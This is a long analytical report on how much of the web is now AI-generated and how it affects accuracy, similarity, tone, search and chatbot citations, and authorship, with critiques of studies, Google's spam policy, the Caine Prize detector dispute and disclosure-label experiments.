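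The newspaper audit found errors in 41 of 100 AI-generated articles and 5 of 100 human-written ones. It counted articles with errors, not individual false claims, and an article that makes more claims is more likely to contain an error. If each article makes five independent claims and 5% of claims are false, 23% of articles contain an error (1 − 0.95⁵). If 40% of claims are false, 92% of articles do. In this example, false claims become eight times as common, but articles with errors become only four times as common. The audit also counted unsupported claims as errors, while Dolezal's checkers would have marked many of them "not enough evidence", so both results can be right.

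Sampling one page per site is reasonable for describing websites, but it gives a content farm with 16,000 articles the same weight as a dentist's one-page site. If the largest farms contain most of the errors, readers could encounter many more errors than this sample suggests.

### Are pages more alike in meaning?

Dolezal and colleagues measured the similarity between pages with embeddings. A small language model called an encoder turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. Comparing two lists gives a score near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. Pairs of AI pages averaged 0.0701, 33% higher than the 0.0526 average for pairs of other pages.

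Both scores are close to zero because two random web pages are rarely related. The effect on the whole web is smaller still. If 35% of pages are AI-generated, only about 12% of pairs (0.35 × 0.35) consist of two AI-generated pages. If mixed pairs are no more alike than human ones, the average for all pairs rises from 0.0526 to 0.0547, or by 4%. It could rise further if later models are trained on these pages and reproduce their sameness.

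Embeddings also reflect a page's subject more than its opinions. An article for heat pumps and one against them would probably get a high similarity score. The measure is therefore a poor test of the survey's statement about "unique ideas and diverse viewpoints".

He and Govindan, and Visokay and colleagues, both found that AI text is concentrated on commercial sites, so the kind of page may explain part of the 33%. Two roofing companies will have similar pages whoever writes them, unlike two personal blogs, which can be about anything. Dolezal and colleagues did not compare AI and human pages of the same kind.

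Text length is another possible cause. In August 2026 Fengming Liu reported that conservative Reddit users had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. He withdrew the finding three months later in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026). The users' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, and his similarity score had changed with their length.

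Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show how much text length can affect measured similarity. They cut 20,000 long comments to various lengths, from the first 10 words to the first 150. The longer versions were more alike, and the increase in similarity was eight times the change Liu had originally reported. When they replaced every Reddit comment with a random one of the same length, the random comments still reproduced 81% of the supposed difference between conservatives and progressives. Answers on two technical question-and-answer sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, seemed to converge after ChatGPT's release, but random answers of the same length seemed to converge even more.

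This doesn't refute the web study, because Dolezal and colleagues used an encoder trained to compare texts, unlike the one in Liu's first analysis. But text length strongly affected one of the two such encoders that Liu and Shu tried, and Dolezal and colleagues did not adjust for length. If AI pages tend to be longer or shorter than others, that could account for some of the 33%.

Experiments are more convincing because they control who gets help from AI. Liu and Shu re-examined 293 short stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some writers first saw an idea from a language model. Those writers' stories were more alike with every encoder used to measure similarity. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared countries with and without access to a petition website's built-in AI writing tool.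 Access raised the average similarity between petitions by 23%, from 0.240 to 0.296, but Liu and Shu list this among the studies that changes in text length could have distorted. AI help probably makes texts on the same task more alike, but the size of the effect on the whole web is very uncertain.

AI can also make coverage more varied. Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, simulated what would happen if language models rewrote some of 104,761 Danish news articles from 2022. Danish outlets share a lot of copy from one news agency, and rewriting single articles made the coverage of each topic less uniform. About half of this effect came from an instruction to make the new article different. Articles not based on agency copy were more varied to begin with, and the same kind of rewriting made them more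 uniform.

The extra variety was not much of an improvement. One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, left out the names of people, places and organisations more than twice as often as human journalists adapting the same sources, so a reader would get more versions of the story with fewer facts in each. Dolezal and colleagues mention more promising uses, such as helping people write in a second language, but did not measure whether these have improved the web.

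### Is the writing more cheerful?

The evidence on tone is stronger. Dolezal and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on the first 500 characters of each page, and AI pages averaged a positive score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other pages. The classifier was trained on Twitter posts, so it may misjudge some web pages. The opening of a business page may also be more positive than the rest, since that is where the owner is most likely to welcome customers.

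Still, differences in the kind of site can't easily explain a gap this large. In He and Govindan's sample, the share of sites with a clear financial incentive was about 20 percentage points higher among AI-generated sites than among others. Even if every page with such an incentive scored 1 and every other page scored 0, that difference would produce a gap of only 0.20, and the measured gap was 0.36. The calculation is rough because the two studies used different samples, but it suggests that language models themselves write more cheerfully.

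A plausible reason is the way companies train models. People rate a model's answers during training, and *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) suggests that these ratings may reward wording that sounds helpful, safe or sophisticated. This does little harm on a hairdresser's website, but on a page about a drug's side effects, a cheerful tone could make a real risk seem smaller even if every statement is true.

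### Links, padding and style

The other null results come from weak measures. Dolezal and colleagues say they measured links to outside sources by removing menus and footers and counting every link that was left. That would include a "Book now" button or a link to another page on the same site, so the count is a poor measure of whether authors name their sources.

The paper measures padding by how much gzip, a standard compression program, can shrink each text. Gzip saves space by replacing repeated strings of characters, so a page that repeats one sentence ten times compresses much better than a page that makes the same empty point in ten different ways. The paper defines the compression ratio in two opposite ways, but the direction hardly matters because the correlation is only −0.02.

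Dolezal and colleagues also describe the style measure in two ways. In their results, they mention comparing "writing style embeddings". In their methods, they describe a simpler calculation, which lists the distinct three-character sequences near the start of each page, then divides the number that two pages share by the number that appear in either.

This measure would miss most of what people notice about AI writing. Suppose two pages have 900 sequences each and share 400 of them. Their overlap is 400 ÷ 1,400, or 28.6%. If both authors add the word "delve", the pages gain at most five new shared sequences, counting the spaces around the word, and the overlap rises to at most 28.8%. Repeating the word adds nothing, because each sequence counts only once.

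Counts of particular words and punctuation marks do show a change. Pew Research Center counted em dashes, stock words and two other features on pages dated after ChatGPT's release.

| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Mid-2024 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.6 | 11.2 |
| Commas before "and" in lists | 34.0 | 44.1 | 55.5 |
| Words typical of AI text | 11.9 | 23.6 | 26.0 |
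| Phrases like "it's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Em dashes became more common only after the rise in stock words had levelled off, perhaps because newer models write differently. The early 2023 figures are probably the least reliable, because few pages in those scans could have been published after ChatGPT's release. Even in 2026, one of the 27 or so stock words and phrases appeared only about once every 385 words, and the list includes ordinary words such as "key" and "significant".

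Juzek found a similar change in news without relying on a hand-picked list. He cut news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in half, had the language model GPT-4.1-mini complete them, and compared its endings with the real ones. In 100,000 English examples, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 endings, while human writers used it in 16. For each of 34 languages, he took the 20 words the model overused most and counted them in news from before and after ChatGPT's release.

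These words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages. Their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while the frequency of words that people and the model used equally often fell by 4.5%. The increase was 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German, but the words became 33.2% less frequent in Persian and 29.9% less frequent in Japanese. The mix of news sites in the collection changes from year to year, which may explain some of these differences. The average increase also depends on how many words are included, and drops to 9.9% with the top 50. Verbs meaning "emphasize" were among the words the model overused in 24 languages, so writers in many countries may be picking up the same habits by publishing AI text or imitating it.

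Other studies have less clear results. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found that recent style changes in Wikipedia articles mostly match the tendencies of language models. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) tested whether growing AI use could predict a loss of stylistic variety in 379,583 local news articles from the publisher Patch, and found no significant effect (p = 0.114). That test covered only 71 months and used so many variables that it could easily have missed an effect.

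A few phrases can spread widely while most writing stays as varied as before. Models also differ in which words they overuse, and Juzek's rankings of these words for GPT and Google's Gemini agreed only moderately. The evidence supports a modest shift towards certain words and punctuation marks, but not convergence on a single generic style.

### What Americans believe

Dolezal and colleagues surveyed 853 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity, and put each statement to about 300 of them. A majority agreed with each of the six. The most popular belief, that individual styles are disappearing, had no significant support in the web data. The data supported two of the beliefs, including the belief that ideas are becoming less diverse, which had nearly the fewest supporters.

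On the accuracy question, the paper reports that 75.1% agreed, 14.3% were neutral and 20.6% disagreed. These figures add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. A single wrong digit would explain the error, since the total would be 100% if 65.1% agreed or if 10.6% disagreed. The lower figure for agreement fits better with the study's overall rates for all six questions, so about two thirds is the safer estimate of how many agreed.

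Among those who took a side, people with a negative view of AI's effect on society agreed with the statements 91.3% of the time, compared with 71.1% for everyone else. People who rarely used AI also agreed more often than regular users (88.3% against 76.2%). The totals may be somewhat too high, because every statement described a change for the worse and some people tend to agree with any survey statement.

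Readers may also wrongly blame AI for making the web worse when they come across dull articles written by people. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) notes that human writing can strike readers as "slop", a word for generic, low-quality text that looks AI-generated.

But the public could be right even if the survey and the web data disagree on accuracy. The survey statement was about "encountering" false information more often, and people mostly read what search engines, social media and chatbots show them, not a random sample with one page per site. If those services favour pages with more errors, readers could be seeing more false claims even if the average new page is as accurate as it was in 2022.

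## Do search engines and chatbots pass it on to readers?

The AI share of published pages is a poor guide to what people read, because a page can be online for years without a single reader. Graphite classified about half of new English articles as AI-generated, but it did not measure their visits and suspects they get fewer than human-written ones. People usually find an unfamiliar page through a search engine or a chatbot that searches the web and cites what it finds. Researchers can test both by entering questions and checking the results, though a page that appears there may still go unread.

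### What Bing and Google show

Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 random articles from the advice site wikiHow and collected the first 20 results for each. For 43.8% of the queries, at least one of the first 10 results led to a site consisting mostly of AI-generated prose. The share of queries with at least one such result rose to 63.5% across all 20 results.

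Bing ranked these sites almost as high as others. Their median position was 12, compared with 11 for the rest, and sites of both kinds appeared in the results about six times each.

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* seems to contradict this. In June 2025, the firm collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms. It classified 86% of the English articles among them as written by people and 14% as AI-generated.

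| | He and Govindan | Graphite |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Bing | Google |
| Searches | How-to titles | Search terms in ten subject areas |
| Counted as AI | Sites consisting mostly of AI-generated prose | Articles more than half AI-generated |
| Detector | Binoculars, on 15 pages per site | Surfer, on 500-word pieces of each article |
| Searches with AI text in the top ten | 43.8% | Not reported |
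| AI share of the results that could be classified | About 14% (calculated below) | 14% |

The figures seem to conflict mostly because they use different units. He and Govindan's 43.8% is the share of searches with at least one AI-generated site in the top ten. They found 2,470 such sites, which appeared 6.1 times each on average, so these sites account for about 15,000 of the 200,000 results, or 7.5%. But only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites in the results had enough suitable pages to classify. Among results that led to those 18,169 sites, the AI share was about 14%, the same as Graphite's figure.

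If 14% of Google's results were AI-generated and those were spread randomly across searches, 78% of searches would have at least one in the top ten (1 − 0.86¹⁰). The real figure is probably lower, because many results are not articles and AI articles cluster in certain subjects.

The studies both arrive at 14% partly by chance, since they also differ in other ways. Surfer wrongly flags 4.2% of human articles as AI-generated and misses 0.6% of AI articles, although Axios notes that Graphite tested for misses only on text from GPT-4o. Correcting for these error rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula lowers Graphite's 14% to about 10%. Binoculars, by contrast, misses text from many newer models. He and Govindan also don't count a lone AI article on a mostly human-written site, but Graphite does.

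The amount of AI text in search results also depends on the queries. In Graphite's data, the share of articles that Surfer rated more than 90% AI-generated ranged from 4.5% for food to 14.1% for productivity. Google may also filter out more AI text than Bing does, but these two studies can't establish that because the same queries weren't run on both engines.

Graphite has better evidence that AI articles rank lower on Google. Only 7% of the articles in first place were AI-generated, half the overall share. After correcting for human articles wrongly flagged as AI, the share is about 3% in first place and 10% overall. Graphite also picked one AI article and one human article at random for each search term that had both, and the human articles ranked higher on average (p < 0.000001).

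That doesn't mean Google recognises AI text and demotes it. AI text is more common on sites that few others link to, and such sites tend to rank low whoever writes them. Graphite, which sells advice on becoming more visible in search, acknowledges that many other factors affect ranking.

### What chatbots cite

Graphite also turned 1,000 of its search terms into questions for ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Of the articles each tool cited, 82% were human-written and 18% AI-generated.

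In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots that can search the web. The answers cited 26,266 different sources. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and the detector Pangram labelled about 16% of those 19,154 AI-generated.

| Chatbot | Sources per answer | AI-generated share of sources | AI-generated sources per question |
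|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8.4 | 27.8% | 2.3 |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 14.7% | 1.1 |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 9.4% | 0.7 |
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 7.3% | 1.1 |

The last column shows the number of different AI-generated sources divided by the 712 questions. ChatGPT has the lowest share of AI-generated sources, but it cites about twice as many sources as Gemini, so its users get just as many AI-generated ones.

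Allaham and Diakopoulos's shares for individual chatbots are probably too low, because they seem to have divided by all the sources a chatbot cited, including videos, PDFs and other pages whose text they couldn't extract. If they could read 73% of ChatGPT's sources, as they could overall, ChatGPT's share would be about 10%. Graphite's estimate for ChatGPT falls from 18% to 14.5% after correcting for Surfer's errors, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Graphite's choice of questions and its restriction to articles could explain the remaining difference.

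Pangram may also have missed some AI text. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tested it on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, it classified about 31% as human. Some of those articles may have been human-written, so 31% isn't a reliable error rate, but the researchers treat their 16% as a minimum.

Most of the AI-generated sources came from obscure sites. The 25 most-cited sites, led by Wikipedia, received 23.8% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources. Two thirds of the sites with any AI-generated source had just one. A chatbot that cites a wide range of sites therefore cites many that nobody has vetted. One of the more frequent AI-generated sources was factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and admits that it isn't perfect. A reader who checks a chatbot's citation to it finds the output of another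 AI system.

Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the AI-generated sources were accurate. Some were on PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical papers, where researchers may have used a model only to improve their English. A citation also doesn't show how much of the answer came from that source.

### Do neural search systems prefer AI text?

A keyword search looks for pages that contain the words of the query. A neural retriever instead compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, so it can find a page about boilers for a query about central heating. Embeddings also reflect features of the writing other than its meaning. Several studies have found that neural retrievers tend to rank AI-generated passages above human-written ones with the same content. Researchers call this source bias.

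Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, looked for the origin of this bias. One of their collections paired each of 5,183 scientific texts with a version that the language model Llama 2 had reworded without changing the meaning. They mixed the originals and the reworded versions together, ran 300 queries and recorded how often each version of the right text came first.

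A retriever called Contriever initially ranked the human-written version first for 27.7% of queries and the AI-written version first for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, a widely used set of search queries with passages that people have marked as relevant, it ranked the human version first for 24.0% of queries and the AI version first for 31.0%. The same reversal occurred in a larger collection of general questions.

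Other retrievers had no consistent preference before this training. One of them, E5, favoured AI text in the scientific collection (20.3% against 5.3%) and human text in the general one (33.2% against 19.7%). Xion and Nejdl conclude that the bias comes from training and isn't built into neural retrievers.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, reached a similar conclusion after testing 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance judgments favoured AI text in all 14 collections, although nine of the 70 differences were not statistically significant. The other eight had mixed preferences, and one, BCE, favoured human text in 12 collections.

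Huang and colleagues propose that retrievers favor AI text because of patterns in their training data. During training, a retriever is given a query with one relevant passage and several others, and learns to score the relevant one higher. In MS MARCO, the relevant passages are on average more predictable to a language model than the others and use slightly more specific words. AI-generated passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. The retriever can therefore improve its training results by scoring this style higher whatever the query is about, and it later scores AI text higher for the same reason.

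However, predictability alone explains very little. Across 57.6 million query-passage pairs, its correlation with the retrievers' scores was about 0.02 to 0.03. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the trained retrievers and found that it identified relevant passages little better than chance. Huang and colleagues argue that the two features are only examples of a broader difference in style. As evidence, they reduced the bias both by choosing training examples that were more alike in style and by removing the part of the embeddings that reflects this difference.

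The effect of this bias on the open web is uncertain. The experiments compare two versions of the same passage, whereas a real AI-generated page competes with pages that have different content. Commercial search engines also use links and many other signals, and research cited by He and Govindan found no such bias in keyword search. Graphite's ranking results suggest that on Google, other factors outweigh any preference for AI text. The bias could matter more in a company's own chatbot if the chatbot uses only a neural retriever to find documents.

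### Google's rule against mass-produced pages

Google's policy on "scaled content abuse" forbids generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users. Google gives five examples:

- using AI tools to generate many pages without adding value
- copying text from other sites, including with automatic rewording or translation
- combining material from different pages without adding value
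- spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are
- publishing pages that contain search terms but make little sense

The policy applies to such content "no matter how it's created", so it prohibits a thousand worthless articles by freelancers but not a useful AI-generated guide.

Google used to prohibit automatically generated content. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*, says the rule stopped working once language models wrote fluently and a little human editing could hide their involvement. Taken literally, it would also have covered useful automation such as weather forecasts and the Associated Press's earnings stories. Google (2023) advised publishers to aim for original, high-quality content however they produced it. It announced its present policy in March 2024.

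The weakness of this approach is that a page doesn't show why someone made it. According to Rijo, Google has never said how many pages, or what publishing rate, would break the rule. Its automatic system, SpamBrain, demotes sites without notice. Human reviewers can also penalise a site, but the owner then gets a notice and can appeal. Pages that break the rule can also lose Google's advertising, which would cut off the main income of many content farms.

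One well-known case predates the policy. In November 2023 the marketer Jake Ward boasted of an "SEO heist" (SEO is search engine optimisation, or making pages rank higher in search results). He had taken the list of pages on Exceljet, a site that teaches people to use spreadsheets, and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a startup called Causal. Rijo reports that Causal's visits fell from about 610,000 in early October to 190,000 by mid-December.

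After introducing the policy, Google said in *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) that users would see 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content. That is Google's own figure, and it includes human writing. Graphite found that 12% of the articles in Google's results were AI-generated in May 2024 and 14% in June 2025. It used different detectors for the two dates, so the small rise may not be real, but the figures show no sign of a large fall.

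Google also releases "spam updates" to improve its automatic spam detection. Google's *All incidents reported for Ranking* lists three between January and August 2026, in March, June and August. The August update ran from the 18th to the 21st and applied to all languages. PPC Land's *Google's third spam update of 2026 hits every language and region* (2026) points out that Google didn't name a target.

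Most of what outsiders know about the effects of Google's August 2026 spam update comes from consultants. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, relays reports that the update caught mass-produced AI text. Gabe (2026), in *The August 2026 Google Spam Update*, describes four unnamed sites that lost much of their visibility. One had published AI-generated and other mass-produced pages on a subject where bad advice can harm people's health or finances. Gabe adds that a site hit by an update can also drop out of Google's AI answers, and that recovery usually takes months.

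These cases show that some sites with a lot of AI text lost their rankings, but not how many others kept theirs. Gabe chose his cases from sites that had already dropped, and the owners of some had asked him for help. A better test would be to send the same queries to Google before and after an update and compare the share of AI text in the results. The Bing and Graphite studies can't be used for this because both use results collected in 2025.

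Enforcement has continued since August. Ray (2026), in *Prediction*, counts a fourth spam update of the year in September, compared with one in all of 2025. In October, Google updated its guidance to say that people must check all AI-generated content for accuracy before publishing it, and it now treats invented authors as a form of deception.

### Pages written for chatbots to quote

Some publishers now write mainly for chatbots, a practice called generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) mentions companies that publish lists ranking their own products first, and others that pay Reddit users to post about them. These companies want chatbots to recommend their products, so it doesn't matter much whether anyone visits the page.

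According to Google's guide for website owners, the model behind its AI answers turns one question into several related searches, retrieves pages through the ordinary ranking system and writes an answer from them. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, it might also search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn". A publisher could use a language model to produce a page for every such search, but Google treats this as scaled content abuse if the main aim is to influence rankings or AI answers.

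The guide also says that special files for AI systems, text cut into small pieces, and wording aimed at machines are unnecessary. Google would have a reason to discourage such tricks even if they worked, and its advice doesn't cover other companies' chatbots.

The search consultant Lily Ray used 100 queries about business software to study one of these tactics, in which companies put themselves first in their own "best of" lists. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when Google's AI answers cited such a list, 83% of them did not recommend the company that published it, so a company's list can contribute to an answer that recommends only its competitors. Google's AI summaries also cited these lists 38% less than before.

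The tactic may still be worthwhile, because the other 17% of those answers did recommend the company and a list costs little to generate. Showing whether the list helped would require comparing how often Google recommended similar companies without one. The results also cover only one kind of product, and Ray earns money by helping companies that Google has penalised.

If many companies copy what chatbots recommend, the chatbots' answers could become more alike. Axios reports that Graphite simulated this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models first answered questions such as "What is the best restaurant in San Francisco?" using real web pages. Graphite then turned their answers into new articles, which the models used as sources in the next round. The models became increasingly likely to make the same recommendations. In a real search, however, the new articles would have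 to compete with reviews by people who had eaten at the restaurants.

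## Who is the author, and must readers be told?

A reader who finds a mistake on a machine-written page may want to know who wrote it, and there are at least five candidates: the programmer who built the software, the supplier of the data, the person who wrote the prompt, the editor and the publisher. A language model chooses most of the words in an AI-generated article, but it can't answer a complaint or print a correction. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic journals, decided in 2023 that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work.

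The sociologist Erving Goffman separated writing from responsibility in his essay *Footing* (1979), which divides the speaker into three roles. The animator utters the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the person whose position they express. When a minister reads out a speechwriter's text, the minister is both animator and principal, and the speechwriter is the author. If the minister breaks a promise made in the speech, voters blame the minister. A program can act as animator and author, but the principal must be a person or an organisation.

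### Credit and responsibility in three texts

| Text | Who chose the facts | Who chose the words | Who answers to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template report on Millbrook's win | The people who wrote the selection rules, using the league's data | The people who wrote the templates | The publisher |
| Article generated from a title | The model | The model | The publisher |
| Human draft that a model revised | The writer | The writer and the model | The writer and the publisher |

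The person who wrote the phrase "came from two goals down to beat" wrote that part of the report, despite never having heard of Sam Reed. The programmer who wrote the rule for when the phrase appears also has a claim to authorship. The league's data service supplied every fact, but it is no more an author than a witness whom a reporter interviews. A fair byline would name the sports desk and the software team, and credit the data service separately.

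Someone who only types "How to bleed a radiator" into a chatbot has a weak claim to be the author of the resulting article. They have done roughly what an editor does when commissioning an article, and editors don't get a byline for that. A longer prompt strengthens the claim. If it contains the facts, the argument and several finished sentences, the prompter has written part of the article. The engineers who built the model contributed to everything it generates, but they made no decisions about this particular article.

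Authorship is hardest to classify when a model revises a person's draft, because a revision can change any amount of the text. If the model only corrects commas, the person is still the author. If it replaces every sentence but keeps the argument, the person is still the source of the ideas but not of the wording, like a celebrity with a ghostwriter.

A false official alert caused the mistaken Isla Vista earthquake story, and a missing rule for share splits caused the Netflix error. A newsroom that finds the cause knows what to repair. But in both cases the publisher had decided to send out stories that nobody read first, so it owed readers a correction no matter who caused the mistake. When an article is generated from a title, there may be no faulty rule and no false statement in the prompt. Checking the text before publication is then the main protection, and only the publisher can require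 it.

### Invented reporters and generated quotations

In November 2023 Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews under the names of people who did not exist. One was "Drew Ortiz". His biography described a life spent outdoors, and his portrait was for sale on a website of AI-generated faces. An article under his name said that volleyball is tricky to take up without a ball. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, said it had bought the reviews from AdVon Commerce, which had assured it that people wrote and edited all of them, some under pseudonyms. Futurism's sources said that AI had generated some of the material.

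The byline was misleading whichever account is right, because readers assume that the named person wrote the article and stands behind it. When a novelist uses a pseudonym, a real person still wrote the book, and the publisher knows who it is. Readers of Ortiz's reviews also got false information about the reviewer's experience, and that experience is a large part of what makes a product review worth reading.

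Quotations raise the opposite problem, because words that a model generated may be attributed to a real person. The American newspaper audit found apparently AI-generated quotations in a small share of human-written articles. If a company director approved such a statement, the director is its principal, as a minister is for a speechwriter's text, and a reporter who copies it exactly has made no error. If a model made up the words and the director never saw them, the quotation is false. A detector can't distinguish between these cases, since the wording may be identical.

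### The Caine Prize dispute

In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with his story "The Blue Fighter". Days later The Atlantic reported that the detector Pangram had flagged the whole story as AI-generated, except for an excerpt from another author's poem (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*). Kundizeza denied using AI. He said the characters and setting came from his own life, and that critics who pointed to differences from his earlier work misunderstood how writers develop.

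The prize's trustees opened a review on 11 October and announced a month later that the award would stand. Their statement, on the Caine Prize's *Press* page, says that the reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator examined the metadata of four Word drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The review found no evidence of generative AI, and the trustees added that detectors alone cannot reliably determine authorship.

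The detector, Pangram, analyses the wording of the finished story, while the investigator examined metadata. Metadata can show when someone worked on a file, but not whether that person composed each sentence or copied it from elsewhere. Drafts showing how the sentences changed would be better evidence than a total of hours. The trustees say that the author and publisher supplied records of the story's development, but their statement gives few details and doesn't explain why Pangram flagged nearly everything.

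In NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), The Atlantic defended its article by pointing out that Pangram had classified the stories of all 25 previous winners as entirely human. Those stories are the right kind of writing for the comparison, but the sample is small. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 11% of such human-written stories, it would still have about a 5% chance of classifying all 25 correctly (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). Larger tests suggest a far lower error rate, but an average over many kinds of English text may not apply to literary fiction from Harare.

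Kundizeza also suggested that the technology is biased against African writers. The best-known evidence for bias is a 2023 study of detectors that predate Pangram, and NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives in the work of non-native English writers. But people can still be unfair in choosing which texts to check. If they mainly check Black authors' work, Black authors will face most of the false accusations, even if the detector has the same error rate for everyone. All the authors accused in the year's prize disputes were nonwhite, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize, called their treatment racism.

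Other prize organisers have reached different decisions. The Commonwealth Foundation cleared Jamir Nazir, the Trinidadian winner of its short story prize, after a similar review. The organisers of France's Prix Goncourt dropped a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien from their longlist after an investigation, although he too denied using AI.

For 2027 the Caine Prize requires publishers to submit an AI declaration with every story. According to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026), the rules exclude AI translations and AI-generated text, even text that a person has edited or rewritten, but allow spelling and grammar tools. A story that began as a generated draft is therefore ineligible, even if little of the original wording survives. The organisers need the writer's consent before they run an AI detector.

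### What a label does to readers

Declarations depend on honesty, and experiments show that disclosing AI use can make people trust a writer or publisher somewhat less. In an early test, *Readers' Perception of Computer-Generated News*, Andreas Graefe and three colleagues (2018) used the sort of text that templates produce. They had 986 people each rate a sports article and a finance article for credibility, readability and journalistic expertise. They varied the real and stated sources separately, so some people read a computer-written article labelled as human-written and others read the reverse.

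Readers gave higher ratings to articles labelled as human-written, whoever actually wrote them. This effect was small, and the real source mattered more. Readers found the computer-written articles more credible and expert, but less readable. Labelling articles as computer-written therefore lowered readers' opinion of articles they would otherwise have rated quite highly.

*People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. When a headline was labelled as AI-generated, readers judged it less accurate and were less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a human or AI had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Readers mostly assumed that "AI-generated" meant no person had supervised the writing, which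 is often untrue in a newsroom.

An AI label may reduce readers' trust less if it also lists the article's sources. Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon tested real AI-generated news stories on 1,483 Americans in *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (2025). People found news with an AI label less trustworthy, though they did not rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. Adding a list of each article's sources largely removed the loss of trust.

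Rewording the disclosure seems to help less. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report thirteen experiments in which professors, analysts, designers, investment funds and others disclosed using AI. Disclosure reduced trust every time, whether it was voluntary or compulsory and however the researchers framed it. A list of sources may work better than a reassuring phrase because readers can check the sources.

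Labels also do little to protect readers from persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI model had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they judged the message to be, or whether they intended to share it.

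These results differ partly because the experiments measured different things. A reader can think less of a writer for using AI and still accept the argument. In that case, a publisher that discloses its use of AI loses trust while its readers gain little protection.

Undisclosed AI text doesn't carry the same penalty. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, ran an open detector on 995,629 LinkedIn posts and compared posts by the same author. Each 0.1 increase in a post's AI score, which ranges from 0 to 1, was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. The median post had 66 reactions and 5 comments, so the gain is about one extra reaction or comment.

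AI-assisted posts were longer, had fewer links and more often included requests for comments or shares. Such features accounted for 92.4% of the association, and length alone for 59.9%, so the AI prose itself was probably not what attracted readers. The study is observational, and authors may have used AI for the posts that mattered most to them. Still, the pattern gives LinkedIn users no reason to avoid AI, and together with the label experiments it gives them a reason not to disclose that they used it.

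Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls even further when someone else exposes the AI use. A publisher that cares only about trust therefore has to weigh a certain loss against a possible larger one:

> staying silent pays if the chance of exposure < cost of disclosing ÷ cost of exposure

If a publisher loses twice as much trust when others expose its AI use as when it discloses that use itself, staying silent loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. The ratio of two is an assumption, but most publishers probably face a much lower chance of exposure than 50%. So it is unsurprising that so few American newspapers disclosed AI use in the articles that the audit flagged. Better detectors would increase the chance of exposure, and a legal duty to disclose would add a fine to the lost trust.

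### Who owns the text?

Copyright law deals with a narrower question than authorship in general, namely who can stop others from copying a text. The best-known ruling on automatic news comes from China. On 20 August 2018 the internet company Tencent published a midday stock market report by its program Dreamwriter, with a note that the program had written it automatically. A Shanghai company copied the report onto its website the same day, and Tencent sued.

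In December 2019 a district court in Shenzhen ruled that the report was an original work belonging to Tencent, and awarded the company 1,500 yuan, a little over $200. The court accepted that nobody was involved during the two minutes Dreamwriter ran, but treated those minutes as only the last part of the process. Tencent's staff had earlier chosen the data, the conditions that would trigger a story, and the templates and phrases. By this reasoning, the Millbrook report would belong to the publisher whose team prepared the rules.

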